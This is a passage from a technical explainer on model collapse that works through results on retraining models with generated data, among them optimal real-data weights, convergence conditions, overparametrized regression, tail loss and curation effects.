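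Let V be the variance of the current estimate around the truth. The fresh real average has variance 1/n. The generated average carries the old error plus a new sampling error, so its variance is V + 1/n. The next estimate therefore has variance

w²/n + (1 − w)²(V + 1/n).

In the long run this equals V, which gives

V = [w² + (1 − w)²] / (n[1 − (1 − w)²]).

With equal weights on the real and generated data, the long-run error is 0.667/n. If the modeller ignores the generated data, so that the weight on the real data is w = 1, the error is 1/n. The error is smallest at w = 0.618, the reciprocal of the golden ratio, where it is 0.618/n. Any w below 1/3 gives a larger error than ignoring the generated data, and at w = 0.1 the error is 4.3/n.

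The golden ratio comes from the usual rule for combining two independent unbiased estimates, which weights each in inverse proportion to its variance. If w is the resulting weight on the real average, the combination has variance w/n. In the long run the previous estimate also has variance w/n, so the generated average has variance (w + 1)/n, and the rule requires

w = (w + 1)/(w + 2), or w² + w = 1.

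The positive solution is (√5 − 1)/2, or about 0.618. A modeller who applies the rule from the start uses the weights 2/3, 5/8 and 13/21 in rounds 2 to 4. These are ratios of Fibonacci numbers, and the last is within 0.2 percent of the limit.

Generated data help here because the old real data are gone and the previous model is the only record of them. At the best weight, the current real batch contributes 62 percent of the estimate, the previous one 24 percent and the one before that 9 percent. The result is as precise as an estimate from 1.6n real observations. A modeller who could keep the real batches would do much better, since pooling three of them gives an error of 0.33/n.

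A larger generated batch reflects the previous model more accurately. With ten generated points for every real one, the best weight on the real data is 0.27 and the error is 0.27/n. With a hundred, the best weight is 0.095 and the error is 0.095/n. Reaching these errors requires giving the real data far more weight than their share of the batch. If the modeller pools the two kinds of data, weighting every point equally, the error never falls below 0.5/n, however many generated points there are. That is why the earlier chain with one fresh point per 100 generated ones ended with a variance of 0.502. Raising the weight on the fresh point from 1/101 to 0.095 would have cut the variance to 0.095.

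If the generated batch were infinitely large, its average would equal the previous estimate exactly. Giving the real batch at round t a weight of 1/t would then reproduce the average of all real data collected so far, with an error of 1/(nt). He and colleagues come close to this error with a single weight chosen for the planned number of rounds, T. If the generated batches are large enough, the error after T rounds is of order log T/(nT). A fixed weight that does not depend on the number of rounds always leaves a positive error.

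The fitted variance needs a minimum weight on the real data. If the modeller estimates it without bias from m generated points, each round multiplies the expected square of the old estimate's contribution by

(1 − w)²(m + 1)/(m − 1).

If this factor is 1 or more, the mean squared error grows without bound. For m = 100, that happens when w is below about 1 percent. As in the earlier examples, rare runs cause this growth. At the threshold, the median fitted variance is still about 0.6 times the true one.

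He and colleagues show that in large samples the same best weight applies to logistic regression, Poisson regression and many related models, and to estimates that assume no particular family of distributions. However, their scheme requires labels that separate real from generated data, which most of the other theory here does not require.

### Unlabelled data and growing batches

*From Collapse to Improvement* (Bakshi and Chakraborty, 2026) studies a model that estimates the probability of each possible next word after a given context. In each round, every training word comes from the true distribution with probability r and from the latest model otherwise, so r is the expected share of real data in the new batch. The modeller discards the old data and fits the new batch as if it were all real.

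Let Rₜ be the expected squared distance between the fitted and true probabilities, and let C be the chance that two words drawn from the true distribution differ. With nₜ words at round t, the error follows the exact equation

Rₜ = C/nₜ + (1 − 1/nₜ)(1 − rₜ)² Rₜ₋₁.

The first term is new sampling noise, and the second is what remains of the old error. If the batch size and the share of real data stay constant, the error levels off. With 100 words per round and 10 percent real data, it levels off at about five times its first-round value. With no fresh data, it reaches 100 times that value, by which point the model produces only one word.

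The estimates reach the truth only if the sampling noise also vanishes, so the batches must grow. Bakshi and Chakraborty prove that, for any fixed real share r > 0, any batch sizes nₜ that go to infinity are enough. The real share rₜ may even shrink to zero if the sum of rₜ is infinite and the sum of 1/nₜ is finite. The first condition makes old errors fade, and the second keeps the total noise finite. For example, real shares of 1/t and batches that grow like t² meet both conditions.

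Reaching the truth eventually is easier than improving at every round. With 10 percent real data, one condition that guarantees improvement from each round to the next requires batches to grow more than fivefold each time. This condition is sufficient but not necessary, since a model already much worse than its first fit can improve with far less data.

Improving on what the original data allow requires fresh real data. For convex losses, Bakshi and Chakraborty prove that no estimate computed from generated data can beat every estimate computed from the original data. A modeller could take any rule for using the generated data and average its result over all the datasets that the old model might have generated. That average depends only on the original data, and its expected loss is no higher than the rule's. The theorem assumes that the modeller knows how the generated data depend on the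 original data, which is necessary for computing the average. It also doesn't imply that the usual fitting method is the best one for the original data.

### A growing pool without labels

Turgeman and Tirer analyse a different workflow, similar to web crawling, for normal distributions of any dimension. Old data remain available, new real and generated data arrive together, and nobody can reliably separate the two.

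The calculation for the mean extends the earlier one for accumulation. After t batches of equal size, let δ be the error of the pooled average. On average, the next batch is off by (1 − r)δ, because only its generated part inherits the error. Adding the batch to the pool changes the error to

[tδ + (1 − r)δ + e]/(t + 1) = [1 − r/(t + 1)]δ + e/(t + 1),

where e is the new sampling error. With r = 0, the old error stays at full size forever. With any fresh real data, each round removes a fraction r/(t + 1) of it. This fraction is the share of the enlarged pool that consists of newly arrived real data.

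The old error disappears only if these fractions add up to infinity. Turgeman and Tirer prove that the estimates converge to the truth exactly when

Σ (real share of the new batch) × (new batch's share of the enlarged pool) = ∞.

The batch size can stay fixed as the number of rounds goes to infinity, but the new real data's share of the pool, summed over all rounds, must be infinite. This condition is necessary and sufficient for the mean and covariance matrix to converge, and also for the expected squared Wasserstein-2 distance to go to zero. With equal batches, the new batch makes up about 1/t of the pool in round t. If 1 percent of each batch is real, the sum is 0.01 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ...), which is infinite, so the estimates converge.

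A real share that shrinks to zero can pass or fail:

- With a share of 1/ln(t + 2), the terms are about 1/(t ln t), and their sum is infinite. The estimates converge, although only 7 percent of the batch at round one million is real.
- With a share of 1/√t, the terms are about 1/t^1.5, and their sum is finite. Part of the first error remains forever.

In the second case, the estimate doesn't converge to the truth even though the total number of real observations goes to infinity, because they arrive when the pool is already so large that they barely move the estimate. In the first case, the error does go to zero, but only like 1/(ln t)², which is too slow to help in practice. Reducing the error at round 1,000 by a factor of ten would take until about round 3 billion.

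The criterion also shows that keeping old data can do harm. If batches grow like t² and the real share falls like 1/t, each round brings more real data than the last. By Bakshi and Chakraborty's result, a modeller who discards old data then reaches the truth. One who keeps everything does not, because the newest batch makes up about 3/t of the pool, so fresh real data make up about 3/t², and these fractions have a finite sum. The old pool contains plenty of real data, but it also preserves the errors of early models. Bakshi and Chakraborty had seen this in simulations with 50 categories, where accumulating data with a real share of about 1/t did not lead to the truth under either quadratic or cubic growth.

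### How long convergence takes

With a constant real share r, the fractions removed at each round multiply up to a simple power law. The product of the factors 1 − r/s, for s from 2 to t, is roughly proportional to t^−r, so the squared error left over from the first round falls like

t^−2r.

Noise from later rounds fades in the same way. Round s adds a variance of 1/(ns²), of which a fraction (s/t)^2r remains at round t. The total is therefore about

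(1/n) t^−2r × (1 + 2^(2r−2) + 3^(2r−2) + ... + t^(2r−2)).

If r is below one half, the sum in brackets stays finite and the error falls like t^−2r. If r is above one half, the sum grows like t^(2r−1)/(2r − 1), and the error is about 1/((2r − 1)nt). If r is exactly one half, the sum grows like ln t, and the error falls like (ln t)/t.

Turgeman and Tirer's theorem gives the same three rates. They write α for the generated share, so their exponent is −2(1 − α). The rate matches that of purely real data as long as less than half of each batch is generated, and slows steadily as the generated share rises further. At 90 percent generated data, the error falls like t^−0.2, so reducing it tenfold takes 100,000 times as many rounds.

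The table gives the error of the mean from the recursion above, with the error of the first, all-real batch set to 1.

| Generated share of each later batch | Round 10 | Round 100 | Round 1,000 | Round 1 million | Increase in rounds for a tenfold lower error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.10 | 0.010 | 0.0010 | 0.000001 | 10 times |
| 25% | 0.17 | 0.019 | 0.0020 | 0.000002 | 10 times |
| 50% | 0.33 | 0.056 | 0.0079 | 0.000015 | Slightly over 10 times |
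| 75% | 0.70 | 0.27 | 0.088 | 0.0029 | 100 times |
| 90% | 1.12 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.13 | 100,000 times |
| 99% | 1.50 | 1.52 | 1.46 | 1.27 | 10⁵⁰ times |
| 100% | 1.55 | 1.63 | 1.64 | 1.64 | Never |

When most new data are model-generated, the estimate gets worse before it gets better. If the generated share is 90 percent, the error peaks at round 4 and doesn't fall below its starting value until round 24. By then the modeller has collected more than three times as much real data as at the start. At 99 percent, the same recovery takes about 160 billion rounds. By the theorem, this chain eventually converges, but over any feasible number of rounds it behaves more like a chain with no fresh data.

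Turgeman and Tirer prove the rates only for the mean. In their simulations, with four dimensions and 100,000 rounds, the covariance matrix converged at the matching rate. When they retrained an image generator on small photographs, the ordering by share of real data also held at every round.

Amin and colleagues published the same threshold of one half ten months before Turgeman and Tirer, who describe their analysis of unlabelled, accumulating data as the first to their knowledge. The result from Amin and colleagues covers the mean of almost any distribution with finite variance, not just the normal. Turgeman and Tirer add the fitted covariance, changing shares of real data and batch sizes, and the exact condition that separates convergence from failure.

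*Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) uses a geometry based on Fisher information to argue that avoiding collapse takes more human data than earlier work implied.

### Using the pool better

The slow rates come partly from treating every data point alike. Consider a pool of a million points, of which 90 percent are generated and about 100,000 are real. Turgeman and Tirer calculate that detecting the generated points perfectly would make the estimate about a thousand times more efficient, so the unsorted pool is only about as informative as a hundred real observations. When generated data are a minority, the gain from detection stays bounded. With 25 percent generated data, perfect detection would reduce the mean squared error by only a third.

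Detecting generated data gets harder as the model improves. Bakshi and Chakraborty consider the best possible detector, whose two error rates add up to one minus the total variation distance between the real and generated distributions. That distance is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they never overlap. Suppose the distance is 0.1, a tenth of the batch is real, and the detector wrongly rejects 10 percent of the real data. It then accepts 80 percent of the generated data, and the real share rises only from 10 to 11 percent.

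A modeller who knows the real share can do much better without identifying a single real point. The expected average of a new batch is rθ₀ + (1 − r)θ̂ₜ, and the modeller knows θ̂ₜ. Subtracting the generated part gives

[new batch average − (1 − r)θ̂ₜ] / r,

which is an unbiased estimate of the truth with a variance of about 1/(r²n). The errors of different rounds are uncorrelated, so averaging these corrected values over t rounds gives an error of about 1/(r²nt). Bakshi and Chakraborty suggest a correction of this form for word probabilities but leave its analysis for later work.

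With 90 percent generated data, the correction is noisy at first but becomes more accurate than the plain pool after about 130 rounds. At round one million, its error is 0.0001 on the table's scale, compared with 0.13 for the plain pool and 0.00001 for a modeller with perfect labels. The guess for r need not be exact. If the modeller assumes 20 percent real data when the true figure is 10 percent, the old error fades as if half of each batch were real. But the method requires all the generated data to come from a known model, which is far from true of the web.

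Amin and colleagues examine a milder adjustment that gives the first, all-real batch a weight of 1 and every later batch a weight of r. They prove that it beats equal weights when the generated share is high enough. When that share is 90 percent, by the same recursion as in the table, the adjustment removes the initial rise and eventually lowers the error by about 10 percent, but it doesn't change the rate.

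Generated data can do lasting damage to classifiers even when a fixed share of the labels is real. Amin and colleagues study a workflow in which the inputs are always real but the previous classifier supplies some of the labels. Each new classifier is the one that makes the fewest errors on all the data collected so far. Suppose the first batch omits a rare kind of input, and the classifier guesses its label wrongly. When that input appears later, the classifier's labels repeat the mistake and only the real labels are right. If 90 percent of the labels come from the classifier, there is an 80 percent chance that wrong labels stay in the majority forever and the classifier never corrects its mistake.

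Every real observation moves a fitted mean a little towards it, but a minority of labels can have no effect on a majority vote. Any fixed share of real data is therefore enough to bring the mean back to the truth, while this kind of classifier can stop improving once more than half the labels are generated. Amin and colleagues also give a remedy, which again doesn't require knowing in advance which labels are real. A label that contradicts the previous classifier must be real, and a method that learns from these contradictions reduces the error roughly as 1/√t for any fixed real share, provided the modeller knows that share.

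### Results for more general models

Means, word frequencies and normal distributions have simple formulas, but image and language models do not. Bertrand and colleagues (2023), in *On the Stability of Iterative Retraining of Generative Models*, prove a result that covers many smooth models trained by maximum likelihood. Each model learns from the same original real data plus data generated by the latest model. Let λ be the amount of generated data relative to real data. The process is stable near a fixed point if

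λ(1 + Lε/α) < 1/2.

Here ε is the distance between the real distribution and the best model in the class, L limits how fast the curvature of the log-likelihood can change, and α is a lower bound on that curvature. A good model class, a smooth likelihood and a small amount of generated data all make the condition easier to satisfy. If the class contains the true distribution, ε is zero and the condition allows generated data to make up at most a third of the total.

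This limit is sufficient but not necessary. In the earlier example, a mean fitted to the original real data plus an equally large generated batch is stable, even though λ = 1 violates the limit. The result is also local, so it applies only if the first model is already close to the fixed point.

The fixed point is the model fitted to the original real data alone. Small disturbances fade, but the sampling error in those data remains because the workflow adds no fresh real data. Bertrand and colleagues establish stability for a far wider class of models than Turgeman and Tirer do, but not convergence to the truth when the real sample is finite.

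Wang, Niu and Li (2026), in *Can Generative Artificial Intelligence Survive Data Contamination?*, aim for convergence without assuming a parametric model. Their workflow is the unlabelled, growing pool. They assume that the learner would approach any distribution in a broad class at the rate n^−p if it had n independent observations, and that the distance between distributions is convex. Convexity means that the distance to a mixture is at most the weighted average of the distances to its parts. With a constant real share r, they conclude that after t rounds the distance from the truth is at most of order

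t^−min(p, r),

with an extra factor of log t if p = r. For p = 1/2, the usual rate for simple parameters, squaring this distance gives the same powers of t as the calculation for the mean.

This bound also applies to learners that converge slowly, as flexible models often do. If p is 0.1, contamination doesn't worsen the exponent as long as more than 10 percent of each batch is real, because the learner's own error falls more slowly than the error it inherits. The threshold of one half therefore applies only when p = 1/2.

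The proof splits the error into two parts. The first is the distance from the truth to the mixture of real data and old models that produced the pool. By convexity, this is at most the average error of those models multiplied by their share of the pool. The second is the distance from the mixture to the newly fitted model, for which Wang and colleagues use the rate n^−p. They assumed that rate for independent observations, but the pool is not an independent sample, because each batch depends on models fitted to earlier batches.

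For averages, this step is sound because the sampling errors of successive batches are uncorrelated. The paper doesn't show this for learners in general, so the theorem needs the stronger assumption that the learner does equally well on dependent data. The paper's simulations support the conclusion in simple cases. With 50 fresh real points per round for 2,000 rounds, the observed rates for two standard density estimators and a small neural generator broadly matched the predictions.

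Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their assumptions also do not directly cover the Kullback–Leibler divergence or the cross-entropy loss, the usual training objective for language models. Their bound is more general than the formulas of He and colleagues and of Bakshi and Chakraborty, but those formulas are exact for the models they cover, while the bound has unknown constants and could be far from the actual error.

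### Errors that fresh data cannot remove

Fresh data lead the estimates to the truth only if the data come from the right distribution. If the real data have a constant bias, Wang and colleagues' result implies that the estimates converge to the biased distribution. If the bias shrinks over time like t^−q, the estimates converge at the rate t^−min(p, q, r), the slowest of the three rates, so better data collection can eventually undo early distortions.

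A bias in the fitting method remains too, and retraining amplifies it. Suppose every fit adds the same error b to the mean. If the modeller discards old data and a share r of each batch is real, the next model inherits (1 − r) times the current error and adds b, so the error approaches

b + (1 − r)b + (1 − r)²b + ... = b/r.

The final error is b/r, which is 1.1b with 90 percent real data and 10b with 10 percent. Keeping old data slows the approach to this limit but doesn't change it, because the generated part of every new batch adds biased data to the pool.

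The share of real data matters similarly for image generators. *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models* (2026) retrains models on an unlabelled mixture of fresh and generated data. With 10 percent fresh data, the fitted distribution kept spreading as errors built up, while with 90 percent it remained stable. When models have fitting errors, a small share of fresh data can limit the drift, but the estimates reach the truth only if those errors also shrink to zero.

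## What changes when the model has very many parameters?

Most results so far fix the number of parameters and let the sample size n grow. Every estimate is then close to its true value, and errors shrink like 1/n. Large networks can have as many parameters as training examples, or more, and then the estimates may not be close to their true values and the errors may not shrink like 1/n. Linear regression is the simplest model that shows what happens in this case.

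### Labels from the last fit

Take the earlier regression model, in which each label is a weighted sum of d independent normal inputs with variance 1, plus noise with variance σ², and let θ₀ hold the d true weights. Each round draws n new sets of inputs, labels them with the latest fitted weights plus new noise, and fits the next weights by least squares. If X is the table of inputs and ε the noise, the new fit is

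θ̂ₜ = θ̂ₜ₋₁ + (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀε.

The fit recovers the previous weights exactly, apart from an error due to the new noise. On average this error adds σ²d/(n − d − 1) to the squared prediction error on real data, beyond the unavoidable noise. The errors of different rounds are independent, so after T rounds the test error is

T × σ²d/(n − d − 1).

Dohmatob, Feng and Kempe (2024), in *Model Collapse Demystified*, prove a version in which the last fit can use a different sample size. If the earlier fits use n₀ examples each and the last uses n, the error is

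σ²d/(n − d − 1) + (T − 1)σ²d/(n₀ − d − 1).

Even an enormous final sample removes only the first term.

For a fixed d and a large n, each round adds about σ²d/n to the error, as in the few-parameter theory. But with d = 90 inputs and n = 100 examples, each round adds 10σ², while the approximation gives only 0.9σ². Some combinations of inputs barely vary in such a small sample, so their fitted weights are determined almost entirely by noise. The table uses n = 100 and σ² = 1, and assumes that the true weighted sum has variance 10, so a model that always predicts zero has an error of 10.

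| Inputs (d) | Error added per round | Error after 10 rounds | Rounds until the model is no better than predicting zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.11 | 1.1 | 89 |
| 50 | 1.02 | 10.2 | 10 |
| 90 | 10 | 100 | 1 |
| 98 | 98 | 980 | Already worse at round 1 |

For large samples, the number in the last column is the signal-to-noise ratio times (n/d − 1). *Model Collapse Demystified* divides by that factor instead, which would mean that chains with more parameters last longer, but its own error formula implies that they last less long.

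### Fewer examples than parameters

When the number of examples n is smaller than the number of parameters d, infinitely many sets of weights fit the labels perfectly. A common choice is the set with the smallest sum of squared weights, which gradient descent also reaches if it starts from zero. This fit copies the part of the previous weights that the n examples determine and sets the rest to zero.

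Without label noise, each fit to new inputs keeps on average a share n/d of the sum of squared weights, so (n/d)^T is left after T rounds. Dohmatob and colleagues simulated this with d = 300 input features and n = 150 examples per round, where the share halves each round and falls below 0.1 percent after ten. The model ends up predicting zero for everything, even though every training label was an exact copy of the previous model's prediction.

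Label noise changes the endpoint because each round adds noise to the weights. The added noise has an expected sum of squares of σ²n/(d − n − 1), and each later round shrinks that by the same factor n/d. With 300 inputs (d) and 150 examples (n), the expected sum of squares of the accumulated noise levels off at about 2σ². The weights then keep fluctuating around zero with a stationary distribution that does not depend on θ₀, so they retain no information about it. The error stays bounded, so the test for unbounded error would miss this kind of collapse.

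If every round reuses the same inputs, the outcome reverses. The first fit loses half of the signal and later fits lose no more, because the inputs span the same 150 directions each time. But the noise grows without limit, by about σ² per round. Whether a large model loses the signal or diverges can therefore depend on whether each round uses new inputs, which hardly matters for a small model.

### Penalties that compound

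Ridge regression avoids wild estimates by adding a penalty, λ times the sum of squared weights, to the average squared error. With plenty of data, it multiplies the weight of an input with variance s by s/(s + λ). Fitting the next model to the first one's predictions applies the same factor again, so after T rounds the weight is

[s/(s + λ)]^T

times its true value. With λ = 0.1, an input with variance 1 keeps 39 percent of its weight after ten rounds, and an input with variance 0.1 keeps 0.1 percent.

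The sample size doesn't appear in this formula. In the earlier example, the normal prior counted as one data point, so larger batches reduced its influence. A penalty on the average error has the same strength at every sample size unless the modeller reduces λ.

Mobahi, Farajtabar and Bartlett (2020), in *Self-Distillation Amplifies Regularization in Hilbert Space*, analysed this process for much more flexible models. In self-distillation, a developer trains a model, replaces the training labels with its predictions, and trains again on the same inputs. Mobahi et al. prove that the weaker components of the fitted function vanish first, so each round fits the data with effectively fewer components.

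Their modeller fixes a tolerance for the training error instead of fixing λ, and picks the smoothest function whose error is within it. As the labels shrink from round to round, the same tolerance permits a heavier penalty. After finitely many rounds, the zero function is within the tolerance and the model collapses to exactly zero. If the labels have a typical size of 1, the tolerated mean squared error is 0.0001, and the strongest component is ten times the weakest, their bound guarantees at least nine rounds before this happens.

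A few rounds can still help, because noise is often in the weak components. When Mobahi and colleagues repeatedly retrained image classifiers on their own predictions, accuracy on new images first rose and then declined, while agreement with the original training labels fell as the rounds went on. A developer who has real test data can stop when accuracy peaks, which isn't possible for someone who receives labels from the end of an unknown chain.

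Someone fitting a model to generated labels should also choose a different penalty. With real data, the best λ falls as the sample grows, because there is less noise to suppress. With generated labels, the inherited noise stays the same however large the final sample is. *Model Collapse Demystified* works out the best rate for inputs whose variances fall off as a power law, when the final labels have no noise of their own. In effect, if the labels come from a chain of T models trained on n₀ examples each, the penalty should suit a real sample of about n₀/T examples. For a million labels from a chain of ten models trained on 10,000 examples each, that means a penalty suited to roughly 1,000 examples.

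If the modeller instead uses the penalty meant for a million real examples, the final model can copy its predecessors' errors in detail. The test error can then rise as the modeller collects more generated data. This also happened in the paper's experiments with flexible regressions on images of handwritten digits.

### When rare items disappear

The error of large models usually falls steadily as training data increase, a pattern called a scaling law. In *A Tale of Tails*, Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024) study how this law changes when generated data lack rare items. In their simplest model, the i-th most common item has probability proportional to i^−β, with β above 1, and each item has one correct answer. The learner memorises every answer it sees and fails on all other items.

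After n real examples, the learner has typically seen the items whose probability is above 1/n, which are roughly the first n^(1/β). The probability of everything rarer gives an error of order n^−(1−1/β). If a generator only produces the k most common items, the error becomes

n^−(1−1/β) + k^−(β−1),

up to constants. The second term doesn't depend on n. With β = 1.5 and k = 1,000, it is a floor of about 2.4 percent, and generated examples beyond roughly 32,000 add almost nothing.

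The cut at k can come from settings that restrict a language model to likely words, or from a finite training set. A generator trained on n₀ real examples can't reproduce items missing from them, so the error floor is of order n₀^−(1−1/β). Low-temperature sampling favours likely words, which makes rare items rarer but doesn't remove them. It raises the exponent from β to some larger β′, and the error falls like n^−(β−1)/β′. If β is 1.5 and sampling raises it to 2, a tenfold lower error takes 10,000 times as much data instead of 1,000.

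For a chain of generators, *A Tale of Tails* adds the floor once per round, so ten rounds make it about ten times as high. This overstates the loss from sampling alone, because the rarest items disappear in the first few rounds and those that remain are less likely to disappear. For β = 1.5, the earlier formula for how long a word survives gives a floor that rises by a factor of only 1.8 after ten generated rounds and 3.7 after a hundred.

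Mixing in real data eventually removes the floor. If a share π of the examples is real, the error stops falling until n reaches about k^β/π, then falls as if only the real examples counted. With 1 percent real data and k = 1,000, it starts falling again at about 3 million examples. Dohmatob and colleagues found the same pattern in a small network that learned to compute greatest common divisors. They also retrained the language model Llama 2 on its own continuations of Wikipedia text, and replacing 2 percent of the generated data with original text greatly reduced the damage.

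The complete recovery depends on each item having a single correct answer, because generated data are then incomplete but never contradict the real data. If several answers are possible and the generator gets their probabilities wrong, a learner trained on all the real and generated data together reproduces some of that error, however large the sample.

### Can 1 percent of generated data stop progress?

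Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, make this second case precise for regression. Suppose a share p of the labels comes from a generator with the wrong weights, whose predictions differ from the truth by c² in expected squared distance. With ever more data, the pooled fit settles at a weighted average of the two sets of weights. It is off by a fraction p of the generator's error, so for n much larger than d the test error is about

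σ²d/n + p²c².

The second term remains however large n becomes. The abstract states the result for "as little as 1% of the total training dataset", which is correct but easy to misread. At 1 percent, the second term is only 0.0001c². With 100 inputs and c² = σ² = 1, sampling error exceeds it until the dataset has a million examples. The result rules out endless improvement from adding data, but it doesn't show that a small share of generated data does much harm.

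The result in *Strong Model Collapse* is also compatible with the earlier theorems, in which any fixed share of fresh real data brings the estimates back to the truth, because they assume different sources of generated data. In *Strong Model Collapse*, the generator stays fixed and c² is a constant. In the convergence theorems, the latest model generates the data, so the generator's error shrinks as the models improve.

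Dohmatob and colleagues confirm this themselves in a later part of the paper. If each round refits the generator on a mixture with a share p of generated data, the error of one round becomes the c² of the next:

Eₜ = σ²d/n + p²Eₜ₋₁.

This settles at (σ²d/n)/(1 − p²), which goes to zero as n grows. The table compares the two cases for d = 100 and c² = σ² = 1, using the long-run value for the refitted chain.

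| Generated share | Fixed generator, n = 100,000 | Fixed generator, n = 10 million | Refitted generator, n = 100,000 | Refitted generator, n = 10 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.0011 | 0.00011 | 0.0010 | 0.000010 |
| 10% | 0.011 | 0.010 | 0.0010 | 0.000010 |
| 50% | 0.251 | 0.250 | 0.0013 | 0.000013 |
| 90% | 0.811 | 0.810 | 0.0053 | 0.000053 |

When 90 percent of the data is generated, repeated refitting ends with about five times the error of a fit to real data alone. Bakshi and Chakraborty's equation for word probabilities gave the same factor.

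*Strong Model Collapse* argues that refitting may be impractical because it takes many rounds and a lot of real data. In its simulations, refitted models did worse than models trained on the real part of the data alone. The formula implies that refitted models do better if each round uses new real data, because the generated labels then carry information from earlier real batches, as in the golden-ratio example. If every round reuses the same real sample, the generated labels only add noise.

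The web probably contains both kinds of generated data, since the output of old models stays online while new models add their own. Suppose each batch is 10 percent real data, 1 percent from an old fixed generator and 89 percent from the latest model. The latest model's share only repeats the current estimate, so the limit depends only on the real data and the old generator's data, weighted 10 to 1. The final weights are off by 9 percent of the old generator's error, and the floor is 0.008c², about 80 times higher than the formula for a single fit gives. A small amount of persistently wrong data therefore does more harm in a recursive chain than in a single training run.

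Evidence from language models fits the idea that the quality of the generator matters more than the presence of generated data. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) found that one round of training on a mixture of natural and rephrased text did not degrade performance at foreseeable scales, but mixtures with newly written, textbook-style text often did worse. Rephrasing keeps the content of a real document, so c² is presumably small. In *Strong Model Collapse*'s test with small language models, generated stories slowed the improvement from more data, but an eventual plateau was expected rather than observed.

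In simplified neural networks with fixed random features, poor generated data harms larger models more as long as they have fewer adjustable weights than training examples. Once the weights outnumber the examples, extra size can help. Language models with 12 to 24 layers, trained only on generated stories, showed a similar switch. The larger models had lower loss than the smaller ones when trained on fewer than about 10 billion tokens, but higher loss above 30 billion.

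### How much weight the real labels need

Fresh real labels also keep the error bounded when there are more parameters than examples. *Preventing Model Collapse Under Overparametrization* (Garg, Bhattacharya and Sur, 2025) studies a chain of models trained on the same inputs. Each round uses a weighted average of new real labels (weight w) and the previous model's labels (weight 1 − w). When each model uses the smallest parameters that fit these labels perfectly, the noise is lowest at the golden-ratio value, w ≈ 0.618, as in low dimensions.

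The estimates no longer converge to the truth. With twice as many inputs as examples, half of the signal lies in directions the examples don't cover, and no choice of the weight w recovers it. The best w reduces the noise to 62 percent of its level with real labels alone.

For ridge regression, the best w lies between one half and 1. It rises when the signal is strong relative to the noise, and approaches 1 as the penalty gets very heavy. This happens because of the compounding described above. Averaged over the noise, the long-run estimate equals a single ridge fit to real labels with penalty λ/w. Giving the real labels a weight of 0.1 therefore affects the signal as much as multiplying the penalty by ten, and with no real labels the signal disappears.

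Garg and colleagues also examine two less favourable workflows. If the same original labels are reused every round, the best w is 1, so generated labels never help. If new inputs arrive each round but only some receive real labels, pooling all the data fails to prevent collapse for some ratios of parameters to examples, even though real data keeps arriving.

### Fits that involve a choice

A fitting method can fail even when the model has few parameters. Empirical risk minimisation chooses the classifier with the fewest errors on the training data. The VC dimension of a class of classifiers is the largest number of points that the class can label in all possible ways. If it is finite, a basic result of learning theory guarantees that the chosen classifier gets closer to the best one in the class as real data are added.

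Amin and colleagues show that the guarantee fails under recursive labelling, as in the earlier majority-vote example. It fails even for a single threshold on a line, which has one parameter and a VC dimension of 1, and the result extends to classes of any VC dimension. They also construct two algorithms that avoid this failure for every class with finite VC dimension, if computing time doesn't matter.

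High-dimensional regression often also involves choosing which variables to use. A study of gene activity may measure thousands of variables when only a few matter, so analysts first keep the variables most strongly related to the label and then fit a model to those. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (Zhang and Chen, 2026) examines what happens to this screening step when there are fewer examples than variables and the labels come from a chain of models.

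If the variables are uncorrelated, the average signal in the labels shrinks by a factor of n/d each round while the sampling error in the measured correlations does not, so the ranking of variables gradually becomes arbitrary. Without noise in the generated labels, the selection ends up completely random. With 1,000 variables, five of which matter, a random selection of 50 contains all five about once in 4 million tries. On average, such a selection misses 95 percent of the signal.

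A larger screening sample doesn't fully solve the problem, because it only gives a more precise measurement of the current model's weights, which have already drifted. Zhang and Chen prove that, for any fixed sample size, no selection method can do better than random in the worst case after enough rounds. If the variables are correlated, irrelevant ones can rank above relevant ones after a few rounds.

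One experiment used a dataset with 71 observations of 4,088 gene-expression levels. A nonlinear model repeatedly relabelled the data, and three standard screening methods then chose variables. The chosen sets moved away from those based on real labels, and predictions got worse even when the final model used real labels. A final fit can correct the weights of only those variables that the screening step kept.

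Real labels therefore have to be added before the screening. If a fixed share of the screening labels is real, the average gap between relevant and irrelevant variables approaches that share of its original size instead of zero. With 10 percent real labels, the gap shrinks toward a tenth of its original size, which may still be too small to detect with a sample of constant size. Keeping all earlier data makes the sample grow, which prevents the collapse if the relevant variables still rank highest in the pooled data. If correlations have already reversed the ranking, a larger sample makes the wrong selection more likely.

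## What happens when data are selected, or when models shape each other's data?

In most of the chains discussed so far, each model learned from an unfiltered sample of earlier output. In practice, people share the pictures they like, and developers discard answers that look wrong. This selection changes where the parameters end up. Larger batches don't prevent the change, because it doesn't come from sampling error.

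Suppose a filter keeps an output x with probability proportional to w(x), and the next model reproduces the remaining data exactly. Each round multiplies the share of x by w(x) and rescales, so after t rounds

pₜ(x) ∝ p₀(x) w(x)ᵗ.

If two answers start out equally common and the filter keeps one of them 10 percent more often, their shares after one round are 52 and 48 percent, a difference few people would notice. After 50 rounds, the favored answer is 1.1⁵⁰, or about 117, times as common as the other.

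Accumulation makes this much slower, as long as nobody filters the old data again. With batches of equal size, the odds are only about 1.4 to 1 after 50 rounds, although they keep growing roughly as t^0.09.

Fresh, unfiltered real data limit the effect of selection. When the two answers are equally common in the real data, the favoured answer settles at 52 percent if half of each batch is real, 68 percent if a tenth is real, and 95 percent if only 1 percent is real. Keeping old data doesn't change these limits. Without selection, any fixed share of fresh real data would eventually bring a growing pool back to an even split, but with selection an error remains however much data arrive.

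A rare good answer often disappears before selection can make it common. If an answer appears once in a large batch and the filter keeps it 10 percent more often than other answers, it still has about an 82 percent chance of disappearing through random drift.

### Curation by users

The image generator Midjourney shows users four pictures for each request, and they choose which to enlarge. The public dataset JourneyDB collects the enlarged pictures, so anyone who trains on it also trains on those choices. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) models this selection as a user who sees K outputs and picks output x with probability proportional to e^{r(x)}, where the reward r(x) measures how much people like x.

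When K is very large, one round of curation multiplies the share of x by e^(r(x)) and rescales, so w = e^r in the formula above. The effect is weaker when K is smaller. If the rewards differ only slightly, picking one of K outputs has (K − 1)/K of the large-K effect, which is three quarters for a choice among four pictures.

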